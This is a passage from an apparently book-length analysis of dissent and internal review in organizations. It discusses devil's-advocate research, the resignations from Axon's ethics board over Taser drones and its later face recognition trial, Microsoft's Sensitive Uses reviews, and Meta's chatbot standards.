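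In the 1981 interview, Ball called the devil's advocate label a "protective device." Johnson was afraid the public would learn of serious dissent in his administration, so the two men agreed to say, if anyone asked, that Ball was only playing a part. The columnist Joseph Alsop had already reported that the October memo existed. On this account, the label hid from outsiders that a senior official sincerely believed the war was unwinnable. Thomson, by contrast, thought the role comforted people inside the administration. Both could be right, because Ball also believed that White House staff were telling people he filed the opposing brief as a matter of routine. Colleagues who believed that had a reason to take him less seriously.

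### Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent

Psychologists later tested whether people respond differently to an objection when they think the objector is playing a role. Charlan Nemeth, who had long doubted the devil's advocate technique, began the first of two studies at Berkeley in 1998 and describes both in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should receive for pain and suffering. They could choose from eight ranges, the highest starting at $525,000, and everyone favored less than $150,000. Each person read scripted messages that supposedly came from the other three.

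In some groups, all the scripted members agreed with the participant. In others, one argued for high compensation, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both cases. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded whether each thought was the participant's own and which side it favored.

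People who had faced a sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the view they already held. The second group seemed to be persuading themselves that they had been right, although the technique is meant to make people question their views. But this comparison is with sincere dissent, so it does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than no objection at all.

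Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether it would help if the group knew the advocate's real view. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and the researchers' accomplice typed the same dissenting comments in every condition. Some accomplices presented the comments as sincere. Others said they were playing devil's advocate, and the group either did not know the accomplice's real view, knew that the accomplice disagreed with the comments, or knew that the accomplice believed them. Afterward, participants proposed as many solutions as they could, and the researchers scored the number and quality of the solutions.

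Only sincere dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. An appointed advocate did not have this effect, whether or not the advocate believed the argument. The advocate who believed it resembles Ball, who believed the case he was officially only presenting. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a part because they cannot hope to change that person's mind. Ball's situation differs in that his colleagues had known his views long before Johnson gave him the label, and they argued with him hotly.

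A German experiment used participants closer to the people who sit on corporate reviews. For *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) recruited 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organizations and put them in groups of three. In some groups all three members had individually preferred the same option, and in others they were split. Half of the conditions also included a devil's advocate. *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups* (Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, 2008) explains the procedure used in this line of research. A group makes a preliminary choice, such as which of two countries to invest in, then picks further articles to read from one-sentence summaries that show which side each article supports. The researchers measure how strongly the group prefers articles that support its choice.

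Real disagreement counteracted that preference better than a devil's advocate did. But in a review of their research, Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) reported that contrived dissent also reduced the bias. This finding is at odds with the idea that an advocate makes people hold more firmly to their original view, but the two groups of researchers measured different things. A person can privately rehearse arguments for the original view and still agree that the group should read an article against it.

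Other studies report better results for the technique, partly because they compare it with something weaker than sincere dissent. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each team member a different clue to the best solution, and found that teams with a devil's advocate decided better than teams that just talked. Those teams also had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep putting money into a losing course, which is closer to Ball's problem. That tendency fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Giving a sincere minority a formal role may therefore sometimes help it.

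### What carries over to corporate reviews

None of these groups had a chief executive who could overrule everyone, a launch date, or members whose careers depended on the outcome. The researchers mostly measured what people thought, proposed or asked to read, and a company can broaden its executives' thinking in all these ways and still launch on schedule.

In Nemeth's experiments, the researchers also supplied the sincere dissenter. In a company, the alternative to an assigned critic may be silence, because people who disagree expect to be punished or ignored. An official role can give them permission to speak. Nemeth's results are therefore not a reason to abolish red teams, which can also produce evidence as well as arguments. If testers get a model to give dangerous instructions, the transcript shows the same failure whether or not they oppose the launch. Their conviction is more likely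 to matter when the company discusses whether the failure is bad enough to justify a delay. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, finds some support for red teams in mock trials and war games but little general evidence that they improve group decisions. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018) notes that four decades of research on disagreement among managers had produced no consistent findings about its effects.

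The finding most likely to apply to executives is that like-minded groups preparing for a debate choose more opposing articles when they are moderately confident, but not when they are very sure. Kerschreiter and colleagues drew this conclusion from a series of experiments. In one, they asked like-minded groups of German naval trainees whether the country should have a professional army, then let them choose articles to read. Some trainees expected to write an essay justifying their answer, and others expected a debate in which they would have to refute objections. Reading the other side would have helped the debaters prepare, but both sets of trainees strongly preferred articles that agreed with them. In another experiment, high school students discussed shortening their schooling by a year, and those expecting a debate chose about equally from both sides. The researchers add that decision-making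 groups outside the laboratory are often like-minded because of how organizations select and socialize their members. If the finding holds for AI companies, telling executives to expect a challenge from the safety team will have the least effect when they are already certain about the launch.

In Behavioral Scientist's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a procedure that comes closer to real dissent. After deciding to buy a stock, an investment firm requires a written case for why the decision is wrong. The memo takes several days, rather than ten minutes of role-play in a meeting, and its writer has to answer questions about it. But the firm has already decided by then, so the memo's value depends on whether anyone is still willing to cancel the purchase.

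## Outside ethics boards at Google and Axon

Outside advisers usually keep their main jobs whatever the company decides, so they risk less by opposing its plans than an employee or an official like Ball does. But they see only the plans the company shows them. Google set up an outside council in 2019 and closed it almost at once. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an outside ethics board for four years and sometimes took its advice. Axon and the board have both described their disagreements in public, so readers can compare the board's objections with what Axon did next.

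### Google's council and DeepMind's reviewers

In March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would help it apply its AI principles to questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members were unpaid and were due to meet four times a year. Google's research and product teams could ignore their advice. Employees and outsiders objected to some of the members, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one, Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it.

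By the end of the year, the technology journalist Karen Hao had called the council "the most acute example" of ethics washing in AI. But it is a poor example of dissent theater because it never reviewed a product, so nobody knows how Google would have treated its advice. Its design was unpromising because it had little power by the usual criteria for units within an organization, and people who meet every three months would have struggled to keep up with managers who plan launches in weeks. Google did change its plans when employees objected to the council itself, but those employees had no formal role in reviewing the plans.

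DeepMind, the London AI company that Google owns, had already tried a stronger arrangement. In 2016 its health division, which was using the hospital records behind the data scandal that Wagner described, appointed a panel of independent reviewers. They were also unpaid, but they had a budget to commission outside work, such as a security audit, and they published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the second report they pressed the division to be clearer about its business model and its ties to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind its main hospital app would move to Google, and the panel ended. The reviewers left a public record, which Google's council never had time to do. But their panel depended on a corporate structure that Google could change, and Google changed it within months of their questions about independence.

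### Axon's promise not to match faces

Axon announced its AI ethics board in April 2018. Academics, digital rights advocates and police officers sat on the board, which met twice a year, according to MuckRock's *Shifting from Tasers to AI, Axon wants to use terabytes of data*. Jeremy Gillula, a member who worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told MuckRock that the board was advisory and could not directly affect policy.

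Some civil rights groups doubted the board from the start. A coalition of them wrote in a letter, quoted in MPR News' *Body camera maker weighs adding facial recognition technology* (2018), that an ethics process had to center people in the most heavily policed communities or it would "have no legitimacy." Axon also had a commercial reason to want live face recognition. Cameras were getting cheaper, and the technology could help it sell software subscriptions to police departments.

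Axon's AI ethics board recommended against combining face recognition with body cameras, and in June 2019 Axon pledged to honor the recommendation, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes chief executive Rick Smith as saying Axon would not put face matching on its body cameras "at this time," which left room to change course later.

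It is hard to say how much the board changed, because Smith had already expressed much the same view. Biometric Update's *Axon CEO says facial recognition not accurate enough for police body cameras* reports that he said on an August 2018 earnings call that face recognition was not yet accurate enough for police to act on. Advice to hold back a product is easy to take when the chief executive already thinks it isn't ready. But the board's advice helped turn a remark he could easily have dropped a few months later into a public commitment with published reasons, which critics could still cite when Axon went back to the technology.

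Axon's 2020 decision about a social media tool is better evidence of influence. Axon had built a feature for gathering evidence from social media and web pages into Axon Citizen, its service for collecting evidence from the public. Board members worried about privacy, over-policing, faked videos and the safety of people who sent in evidence of police misconduct. Axon disconnected the feature in response, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board releases update on recent work*. The Policing Project, a center at New York University's law school, had an interest in showing that the board mattered because its director, Barry Friedman, chaired the board. Still, its account identifies the feature, the objections and the change, so this counts as a documented reversal, a recorded case in which a company stopped or materially changed a plan after an internal objection. There is also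 no sign that Axon already planned to drop the feature.

The board's members later said that their influence had also led Axon to promote legislation to control license plate readers and to set up a separate coalition of community leaders to comment on its products. They also said that Axon had sometimes rejected their advice. One would expect this mixed record if Axon was weighing the advice, but it would also fit a company that accepted only the advice it could follow with little sacrifice.

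### The vote on the Taser drone

Smith had the idea for a Taser-armed drone before the board reviewed it. In his 2019 book *The End of Killing*, he imagined a shooting at a daycare center in which a microphone detects the gunfire, a drone drops from its mount within a second, and police use it to fire a Taser at the gunman. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) recounts the scene. Friedman said of Smith that the Taser drone was "one of his dreams."

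Axon brought the board a much narrower proposal, Project ION, under which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* describes how the 12 members spent more than a year on it. They quickly ruled out some uses, such as controlling crowds at protests and patrolling the border. But they took the main proposal seriously, partly because the police officers on the board described shootings in their own departments where such a weapon might have saved a life.

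The case against the Taser drone rested largely on how police already used Tasers. The Policing Project had evidence of officers using them on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs, and its attorney Max Isaacs argued that putting the weapon on a drone would magnify the problem. Some board members thought careful design could not make up for the differences in quality among about 18,000 American police agencies. They worried that drones would lead police to use force more often, and that operators watching a screen might see their targets as less than human.

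In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 to recommend against even a small pilot. Members knew that Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls that a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report. Friedman said the board never had a chance to explain its reasons to Smith. Smith was disappointed by the result, but he could have learned much more from the board's reasons than from the vote count.

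Within weeks, gunmen killed people at a supermarket in Buffalo and a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Smith announced that Axon was "officially beginning development" of a remotely operated Taser drone for schools. Fortune (2022) describes his concept video, in which drones sit in ceiling cases like smoke detectors until a teacher presses a panic button and a trained pilot takes over. Axon expected a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024, according to Government Fleet, a trade publication.

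The board had never considered drones in schools. The plan also relied on live video from cameras around the buildings, although members had warned Axon for years against constant real-time surveillance. Friedman told The Markup that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the board, as its operating principles required.

Axon was entitled to reject the board's advice on the pilot, but it had promised to consult the board and didn't do so on the school plan. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members said they had always understood that they were "advisory only," but objected that the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them. An advisory body has little power beyond its right to be heard before a decision. If a company ignores that right whenever the chief executive feels strongly enough, the body can influence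 only the decisions he cares less about.

Smith argued for moving fast. He told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the police response in Uvalde, where officers waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and that he wanted the public to discuss the idea. Friedman agreed that school shootings were a crisis but pointed out that Axon would have nothing to deploy for a couple of years, even on its best timeline. A few weeks of consultation would therefore have delayed deployment very little. The risk of a rival launching first was also a weak reason to hurry, since Smith was announcing an idea and not releasing a product.

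### Why Axon paused the drone

The order of events gives some idea of what worked. Axon announced the plan despite the board's vote and its members' private pleas. The board then criticized the plan publicly, but Smith told the Associated Press he was pressing ahead. On Monday, June 6, nine of the 12 members announced they were resigning, and Axon said the same day that it was pausing the project. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* carries the agency's account.

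The members had been making much the same objections for weeks, so the resignations look like the immediate cause. Smith did not say so, but said the announcement had been meant to "initiate a conversation" and that the public discussion had given him a deeper appreciation of the issues. He called it unfortunate that members had left before Axon had heard or addressed their technical questions. Friedman complained that the board never got to explain its vote, so both men thought a conversation had not taken place, though each blamed the other.

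It's probably impossible to separate the effect of the resignations from the effect of the publicity. Journalists were already covering the plan, and a mass resignation made it a bigger story. If the nine had left quietly, Axon would have had less reason to respond that day. Customers or investors may also have complained to Axon privately. The evidence suggests that advice alone was not enough, since Axon had already received it and gone ahead.

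Axon also gave up fairly little by pausing, since it had no drone to withdraw and no customers waiting for one. In his statement, reproduced by Government Fleet, Smith conceded that Axon's passion for stopping mass shootings had led it to move quickly, and said that the delivery date he had given was "not an actual launch timeline." That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which gave a year for the proof of concept and another for the finished system. But if the dates were loose, Axon gave up less than it appeared from the headlines.

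The members who resigned had not all opposed the drone. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organizer in Chicago, had voted for the pilot. She told The Record that the school plan seemed "fanciful" and not completely thought through, and she worried about the extra surveillance and the cost of putting drones in every school. Members who disagreed about the pilot agreed that Axon should not have announced the school plan as it did, so the resignations were not simply the majority's protest at losing an argument.

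### Resignation as leverage

Like the doubters in Thomson's account of Vietnam, Axon's board members had reasons to stay, because leaving meant losing their influence and their inside view of the industry. Their statement listed the changes they had won and described their "unparalleled view" of what police technology companies were thinking of building, which let them warn the public and legislators.

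Their departure mattered because Axon had benefited from their reputations. Friedman said that outsiders often attacked board members for working with the company at all. Their membership suggested that critical people thought Axon's intentions were good enough to justify working with it, and resigning withdrew that endorsement. They wrote that they had "lost faith in Axon's ability to be a responsible partner." A company that mentions its ethics board to customers can't easily dismiss such a statement from most of the board.

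They also left together and gave their reasons in public. Ball had expected the White House to discredit him if he resigned. Axon would have had a much harder time discrediting nine people who had signed the same letter, most of whom had never depended on the company for a career. An employee who resigns alone, under a nondisclosure agreement, has far less power to embarrass the company.

But members can use this kind of leverage only once. The board soon disbanded, and nobody who had studied Project ION for a year still had a right to see what Axon did next. By January 2023, about seven months later, Smith was showing new drone technology at a company conference and announcing partnerships with drone makers. Axon told The Record that Taser drones in schools were an idea, not a product, and were a long way off. That April it said it saw opportunities to put less-lethal weapons on robots "on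 a longer time horizon." In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian company that makes drones and ground robots for police and military use.

Even so, the pause meant something. Axon reported that it had not shipped a Taser drone to anyone, and in September 2023 a spokesman told The Markup that the work was still at an early stage and nothing was for sale. He also said that interest was highest in areas of public safety where the drone could save officers and the public, which is closer to the use the board had studied than to a drone in every school. The resignations may have helped push Axon away from schools, though weak demand could also explain the shift. Axon did not answer when The Markup asked whether any school districts had requested the product.

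In January 2023 the former members published a report recommending accuracy and safety thresholds for any armed drone, approval by local lawmakers, and a rule that a human must make every decision to use force. Later that year a shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones, partly because the company had not sought meaningful input from its advisers before announcing them. Axon opposed the proposal. It estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it had analyzed, but it did not give The Markup details of the analysis.

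A credible threat to resign might have done more than the resignations, because the members would still have been on the board if it had worked. They wrote that they had pleaded with Axon before the announcement but did not mention threatening to leave. But members who threaten to resign over every disagreement will soon have to do it or lose their credibility.

### The council that replaced the board

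In September 2022 Axon combined what was left of the ethics board with its community coalition to form an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council. Axon said in its announcement, carried by TMCnet (2022), that the council would be independent and would advise on the development and deployment of new products, including AI. Its members are community leaders, restorative justice advocates and academics from the United States and Britain.

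Like the old board, the new council gives advice that does not bind Axon. But an Axon executive vice president led the council, according to The Markup, while Friedman, an outsider, had chaired the old board. The council also reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year," according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. Ethics staff at technology firms had found that early review is an advantage, but if Axon chooses which products the council sees, it can withhold the most contentious ones.

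Outsiders also have less information about the new council than they had about the old board. In 2023 The Markup found that Axon appeared to have removed the old board's reports and recommendations from its website and redirected their page to Smith's letter about pausing the drone. The site had no public reports from the new council and no copy of its operating principles. Axon would not make members available for interviews or say whether they were advising on the armed drone. It has since published a year-end report for 2023.

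The council still existed in 2026. Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists it as an advisory board that gives the company's directors insight into responsible technology and helps Axon develop training, toolkits and product reviews. Access to the directors could matter a lot if the council uses it to object to something management wants, but it could equally amount to a yearly presentation. None of these descriptions mentions an objection by the council or a product that Axon changed because of one. This doesn't show that the council is ineffective, since its members may prefer to argue in private. But with the old board, outsiders could read the advice and see whether Axon followed it.

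### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

On December 2, 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition. About 50 officers would wear them in daylight until the end of the month. The software would look for 6,341 people whom the police had flagged for reasons such as violence or a risk of escape, and another 724 with at least one serious criminal warrant, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Trained reviewers would check the results later at the station, and officers would not learn about matches while on patrol.

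Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, gave Axon's reasons for resuming facial recognition. He wrote that the technology had become significantly more accurate since 2019 and that rules for overseeing it were clearer. Axon had continued lab research during the pause and now needed to learn how the system worked in real conditions. "This is not a launch," he wrote. The company would set the software to make a wrong identification very unlikely, even if it sometimes missed someone on the list, and a human would check every match. Smith described the 2019 pause as Axon's own decision and did not mention the board that had recommended it. He said the company was proceeding with "insights" from the new council but did not say what the council had advised.

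His description of the trial as research is partly fair. It was short, officers could not act on a match in the street, and the police said in a release carried by the Municipal Information Network (2025) that they would review the results before deciding on any further testing. But the cameras were recording members of the public. According to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*, the system would compare the face of everyone within 13 feet of an officer's camera with police mugshots and delete the images that did not match. Axon had also pledged in 2019 to honor a recommendation against putting face recognition on body cameras, and a trial puts it on them even if nobody buys the product.

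Calling the project a trial also affected how closely others examined it. The Edmonton Police Commission, a civilian oversight body, reviewed the plan in September 2025 without objection. Its chair, Ben Henderson, later said it was only proof-of-concept testing to collect data for further assessment. Alberta's privacy commissioner, Diane McLeod, received the police's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement. She said the police needed her approval before starting, and they said they did not need it at the trial stage, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. By Gennai's account, Google had limited its reviewers' role on Bard for a similar reason. In both cases, people justified less scrutiny before the project began by saying it was provisional, although the public was exposed to it even at that stage.

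A "critical fault" stopped the trial's matching for a week, and the police asked for three more weeks in January, according to documents obtained by CBC News and summarized in Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The documents also identified the software's supplier, which Axon had declined to name, as the Israeli company Corsight AI. Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026) describes privacy concerns in the documents, including wording that could allow the police to share sensitive data. In April 2026 McLeod was still reviewing the project, and Henderson said the police would report on the trial before taking any further action.

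Axon announced its next police camera, the Body 5, in October 2026, almost a year after the trial began. The company said the camera had 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models, enough to run current features and ones Axon had yet to develop. Axon (2026) listed translation, scanning of driver's licenses and software to detect a confrontation, but not face recognition.

### Whether a reversal counts after it lapses

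Axon kept face recognition off its body cameras for about six and a half years, while Ball's few victories over escalation in Vietnam lasted a couple of weeks. The delay should count as an effect of the board's advice, even though the company eventually changed course. Axon is the dominant supplier of body cameras in the United States, so the delay gave lawmakers time to act. Several states and dozens of cities tried to restrict police use of the technology in the years around the pause.

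The advice also allowed for a later change. The board had concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on police cameras, and that conclusion should not bind a company forever if the technology improves. Smith made this clear to the public in 2019 by including the words "at this time." Ending the pause because the reasons for it no longer apply is different from ending it because the people who asked for it have left.

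It is difficult to tell which of these happened at Axon. One of the board's main concerns was that face recognition would misidentify women and people of color in particular. The technology has improved, but Axon told the Associated Press in 2025 that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The company may have good evidence that this problem is now small enough, or that human review will catch the errors. Friedman asked Axon to publish its evaluations. He did not oppose testing in principle and called a pilot "a great idea," but he said Axon and the police were going ahead without transparency or accountability.

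If the old board had still existed in 2025, Axon could have rejected its advice on Edmonton too. But the members would have had a right to be consulted and could have published their reasons for disagreeing, as they had started to do with the drone. By resigning in 2022, they helped stop the drone project, at least for a while, but gave up their place in the discussion of the Edmonton trial. Friedman could still criticize the trial, but he had to ask in the press for evidence he might have seen as chair.

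## Internal risk reviews at Microsoft and Meta

Unlike Axon's outside advisers, some internal reviewers have a formal place in the release process, so a project can't go ahead until they have reviewed it. Microsoft has run such a review for high-risk uses of AI since the late 2010s and has described a few projects it turned down. Meta's reviewers had similar power over new features until 2025, when the company began handing most of their work to software. Staff from several Meta departments had also approved chatbot rules that the company disowned after a news agency asked about them.

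### How Microsoft reviews sensitive uses

Microsoft employees must report an AI project to the Sensitive Uses program if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. For example, a system that prioritizes access to health care could affect people's opportunities, and cameras that analyze people in places where they might want to protest could restrict their rights. These criteria, listed in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), have barely changed since 2023.

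The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, runs the program. According to *Governing AI*, a Microsoft policy paper from May 2023, the Sensitive Uses team reviews a reported case with the people building the product and with a "Responsible AI Champion," a colleague in their part of the company whose job includes spotting such issues. They study the project's impact assessment and often consult specialists. If the case is of a new kind or the stakes are especially high, they take it to a panel of Microsoft experts in fields such as engineering, law and human rights. The team then writes requirements that the project must meet before it can move forward, in addition to the rules that apply to all AI at the company.

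According to Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, escalated cases go to the Aether Committee, a group of in-house experts that advises the company's senior leaders. Those leaders decide novel, high-impact cases. Some of this may be out of date, but top executives still oversee the program through a Responsible AI Council led by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott.

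The reviewers can therefore impose conditions on a product team, which few of the ethics workers in the interview studies could do. However, the reviewers have no veto over senior leaders, and they depend on someone reporting the project. Reporting is mandatory and Microsoft trains its staff to recognize sensitive uses, but a team that doesn't think its product is sensitive, or would rather not ask, may never report it.

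In most of the cases Microsoft has described, internal reviews led to conditions on a product rather than a refusal. Its Custom Neural Voice service creates synthetic voices that sound nearly identical to real people's. After several reviews, Microsoft required customers to apply for access and added ways to check that the speaker had consented. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the reviewers' requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and required radiologists to approve each draft before it could enter a patient's record.

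These changes could be significant, but Microsoft has not published the earlier plans, so it is hard to tell how much the reviewers caused. The 2026 report has the same problem in its account of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails and manage calendars. Cowork must get the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's instructions already gave permission. The reviewers may have insisted on this, or the developers may have planned it from the start, perhaps because they knew a review was coming.

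### Case numbers without outcomes

Microsoft has published more figures about its review than most companies, but not as a consistent yearly series. Between July 2019 and May 2023 it processed more than 600 cases, almost 150 of them since July 2022. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put the total at more than 900 submissions, including 300 in 2023, and nearly 70% of that year's cases involved generative AI. For 2024, the company's account of the program put the generative AI share at 77% but gave no total. The latest report lists more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026.

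More than 30% of the cases in that last period concerned AI agents or similar autonomous features. Nearly 30% involved systems Microsoft was building for particular customers, and about a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences.

Microsoft's account of the program in the 2026 report doesn't include the number of refusals, withdrawn projects or cases that senior leaders decided against the reviewers' advice. If the team had turned down 200 of the 1,900 submissions, that would suggest the review had real force, whereas three refusals would give product teams little reason to fear it, though it might still improve products. A count of refusals would also leave out any ideas that employees dropped before review because Microsoft restricts certain uses outright.

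### What Microsoft has refused

In April 2019 Smith said that Microsoft had recently rejected a California law enforcement agency's request for facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. The officers wanted to scan the face of anyone they pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that police would hold innocent women and minorities for questioning disproportionately often, because developers had trained the technology mostly on pictures of white people and men, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns*. Smith said the company had also declined a second facial recognition deal. A spokesman would not name either customer (Claims Journal, 2019).

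Microsoft later confirmed that the California decision came from a Sensitive Uses review. It said that the reviewers judged the use premature, and that the review helped it conclude that facial recognition needed a public debate and new laws. The case is more informative than a general statement of principle because Microsoft has identified the product, the objection, the process and the outcome, and someone could later check whether the company had started selling the same thing to another police force.

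The training module describes what may be the same case, though it does not name the agency. In this version, a law enforcement agency wanted facial recognition for traffic stops, checking people into prison and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved within it. The experts decided against supporting its use in traffic stops. Microsoft explained its concerns, and the customer "decided not to pursue that scenario." Microsoft agreed to help build a trial system for the prison uses, with human control, staff training and a promise that the agency would come back to Microsoft before using it for anything else.

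If the two accounts describe the same customer, the refusal was narrower than it sounded in 2019, and the customer's own decision played a part in it. Reviewers arguably do better work when they separate a use they think they can make safe from one they can't than when they give a flat yes or no. But someone who heard only Smith's version probably wouldn't have guessed that the customer might still have become a facial recognition client.

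In June 2022 Microsoft went further and withdrew existing software that inferred sensitive attributes, including emotions, from people's faces. Sarah Bird, a product manager for its Azure AI service, announced the removal, which was part of bringing the company's products into line with a new version of its Responsible AI Standard. Current Analysis' *Microsoft Updates Its Responsible AI Standard And Adjusts Its Portfolio* (2022) reported that developers would also have to apply to use the remaining facial recognition software and explain how they planned to use it.

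Withdrawing a feature is usually harder than turning down a new customer, because people may already have built products on it. But Bird linked the change to the company's written standard, not to a particular case, so the withdrawal is stronger evidence that Microsoft's rules have consequences than that its reviewers can stop a project.

None of these decisions threatened a product that Microsoft considered central to its future. A police contract is small for a company of its size, and emotion inference was one feature of one service. The decisions show that the review can produce a refusal when the company gives up little, but they don't show what would happen if the reviewers objected to a flagship product. Microsoft addresses that situation in its filing for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where it promises to pause the development and deployment of an advanced model if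 it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce. None of the release case studies in its 2026 report ends in such a pause.

### The ethics team and the rush to ship

While Microsoft was preparing its most urgent AI launch of that period, a new Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, it was shrinking a team whose work included finding the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into its products. The ethics and society team had 30 members in 2020. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft lays off team responsible for AI ethics*, a reorganization in October 2022 cut it to seven.

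Fortune's *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (2023) quotes a recording in which John Montgomery, a vice president for AI, explained the reasons to staff. He said that chief executive Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott were applying "very, very high" pressure to get the latest models to customers quickly. The following March, Schiffer and Newton's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (2023) reported that the company had laid off the team's remaining members.

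Microsoft continued internal review through the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote the rules and ran the Sensitive Uses program, but cut the team that helped designers apply the rules while they were building a product. The company said its overall investment in this kind of work was growing, and its staff counts support that. It counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, more than a third of them full time, and over 400 by the end of the year. Members of the team that was cut told Platformer that they had generally tried to support product development. Employees said the layoffs left no dedicated team to connect the company's principles to product design.

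The review's case numbers kept rising, but they would not reflect this loss even if products were reaching the review with more problems than before.

Scott's position is also awkward. By May 2023 he was co-chairing the Responsible AI Council with Smith, and Montgomery had named him as one of the two executives pressing for speed. An executive responsible for both safety and speed can at least weigh them against each other, and a council without anyone senior from engineering would have trouble getting engineers to listen. But a reviewer who wanted to delay a launch could have had to make the final appeal to a council co-chaired by someone who wanted to speed it up.

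Microsoft's own account of the Bing launch describes a lot of testing. Microsoft staff began probing GPT-4 with OpenAI in late summer 2022, and the company released the product to a limited number of people in February 2023. During that preview, Microsoft learned that very long conversations could make the chatbot behave in unintended ways, so it capped their length. The testers clearly affected the product, but the account does not mention anyone who wanted to launch later, so it does not show whether a reviewer could have changed the schedule.

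### The signatures on Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards." The document ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which chatbot behavior to treat as acceptable, according to Dawn's copy of the story, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, produce false medical information, and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Global News's version of the story notes that, according to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, including its chief ethicist.

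Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said that, after Reuters asked, it had removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. It also said the document had not complied with its broader policies, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. The company introduced new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

Meta's explanation raises the question of what the approvals had been for. The document allowed romantic conversation with a child but not describing sexual actions to a child during role-play. *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids* points out that it also ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. These distinctions suggest that someone had thought about where to draw the line. If that line violated Meta's own policies, several departments had approved a mistake that the company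 was willing to correct within weeks once outsiders knew about it.

Some Meta employees did object to related plans, according to internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general filed in a lawsuit against the company and that Reuters reported on in January 2026. In early 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to offer a product in which adults could create romantic companions under 18, and the company's global head of safety agreed. That March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls, but that the leaders of the AI group had refused and said the decision was chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's.

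The filing contained no messages written by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of picking documents selectively, and said the documents showed him directing that younger users be kept from explicit companions and that adults be prevented from creating underage romantic ones. If so, the safety staff prevailed on stopping adults from creating underage characters but not on parental controls. Shortly before the filing became public, and after a news investigation and several lawsuits, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters until it had a new version with parental controls. Its own staff had asked for such controls almost two years earlier.

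### Replacing reviewers with a questionnaire

Meta also had a broader system for reviewing changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Human reviewers looked for risks to privacy, harm to minors and the spread of false or toxic content, and product teams could not release an update to billions of users without the reviewers' approval. Current and former employees said that Meta's 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission had made the privacy reviews compulsory.

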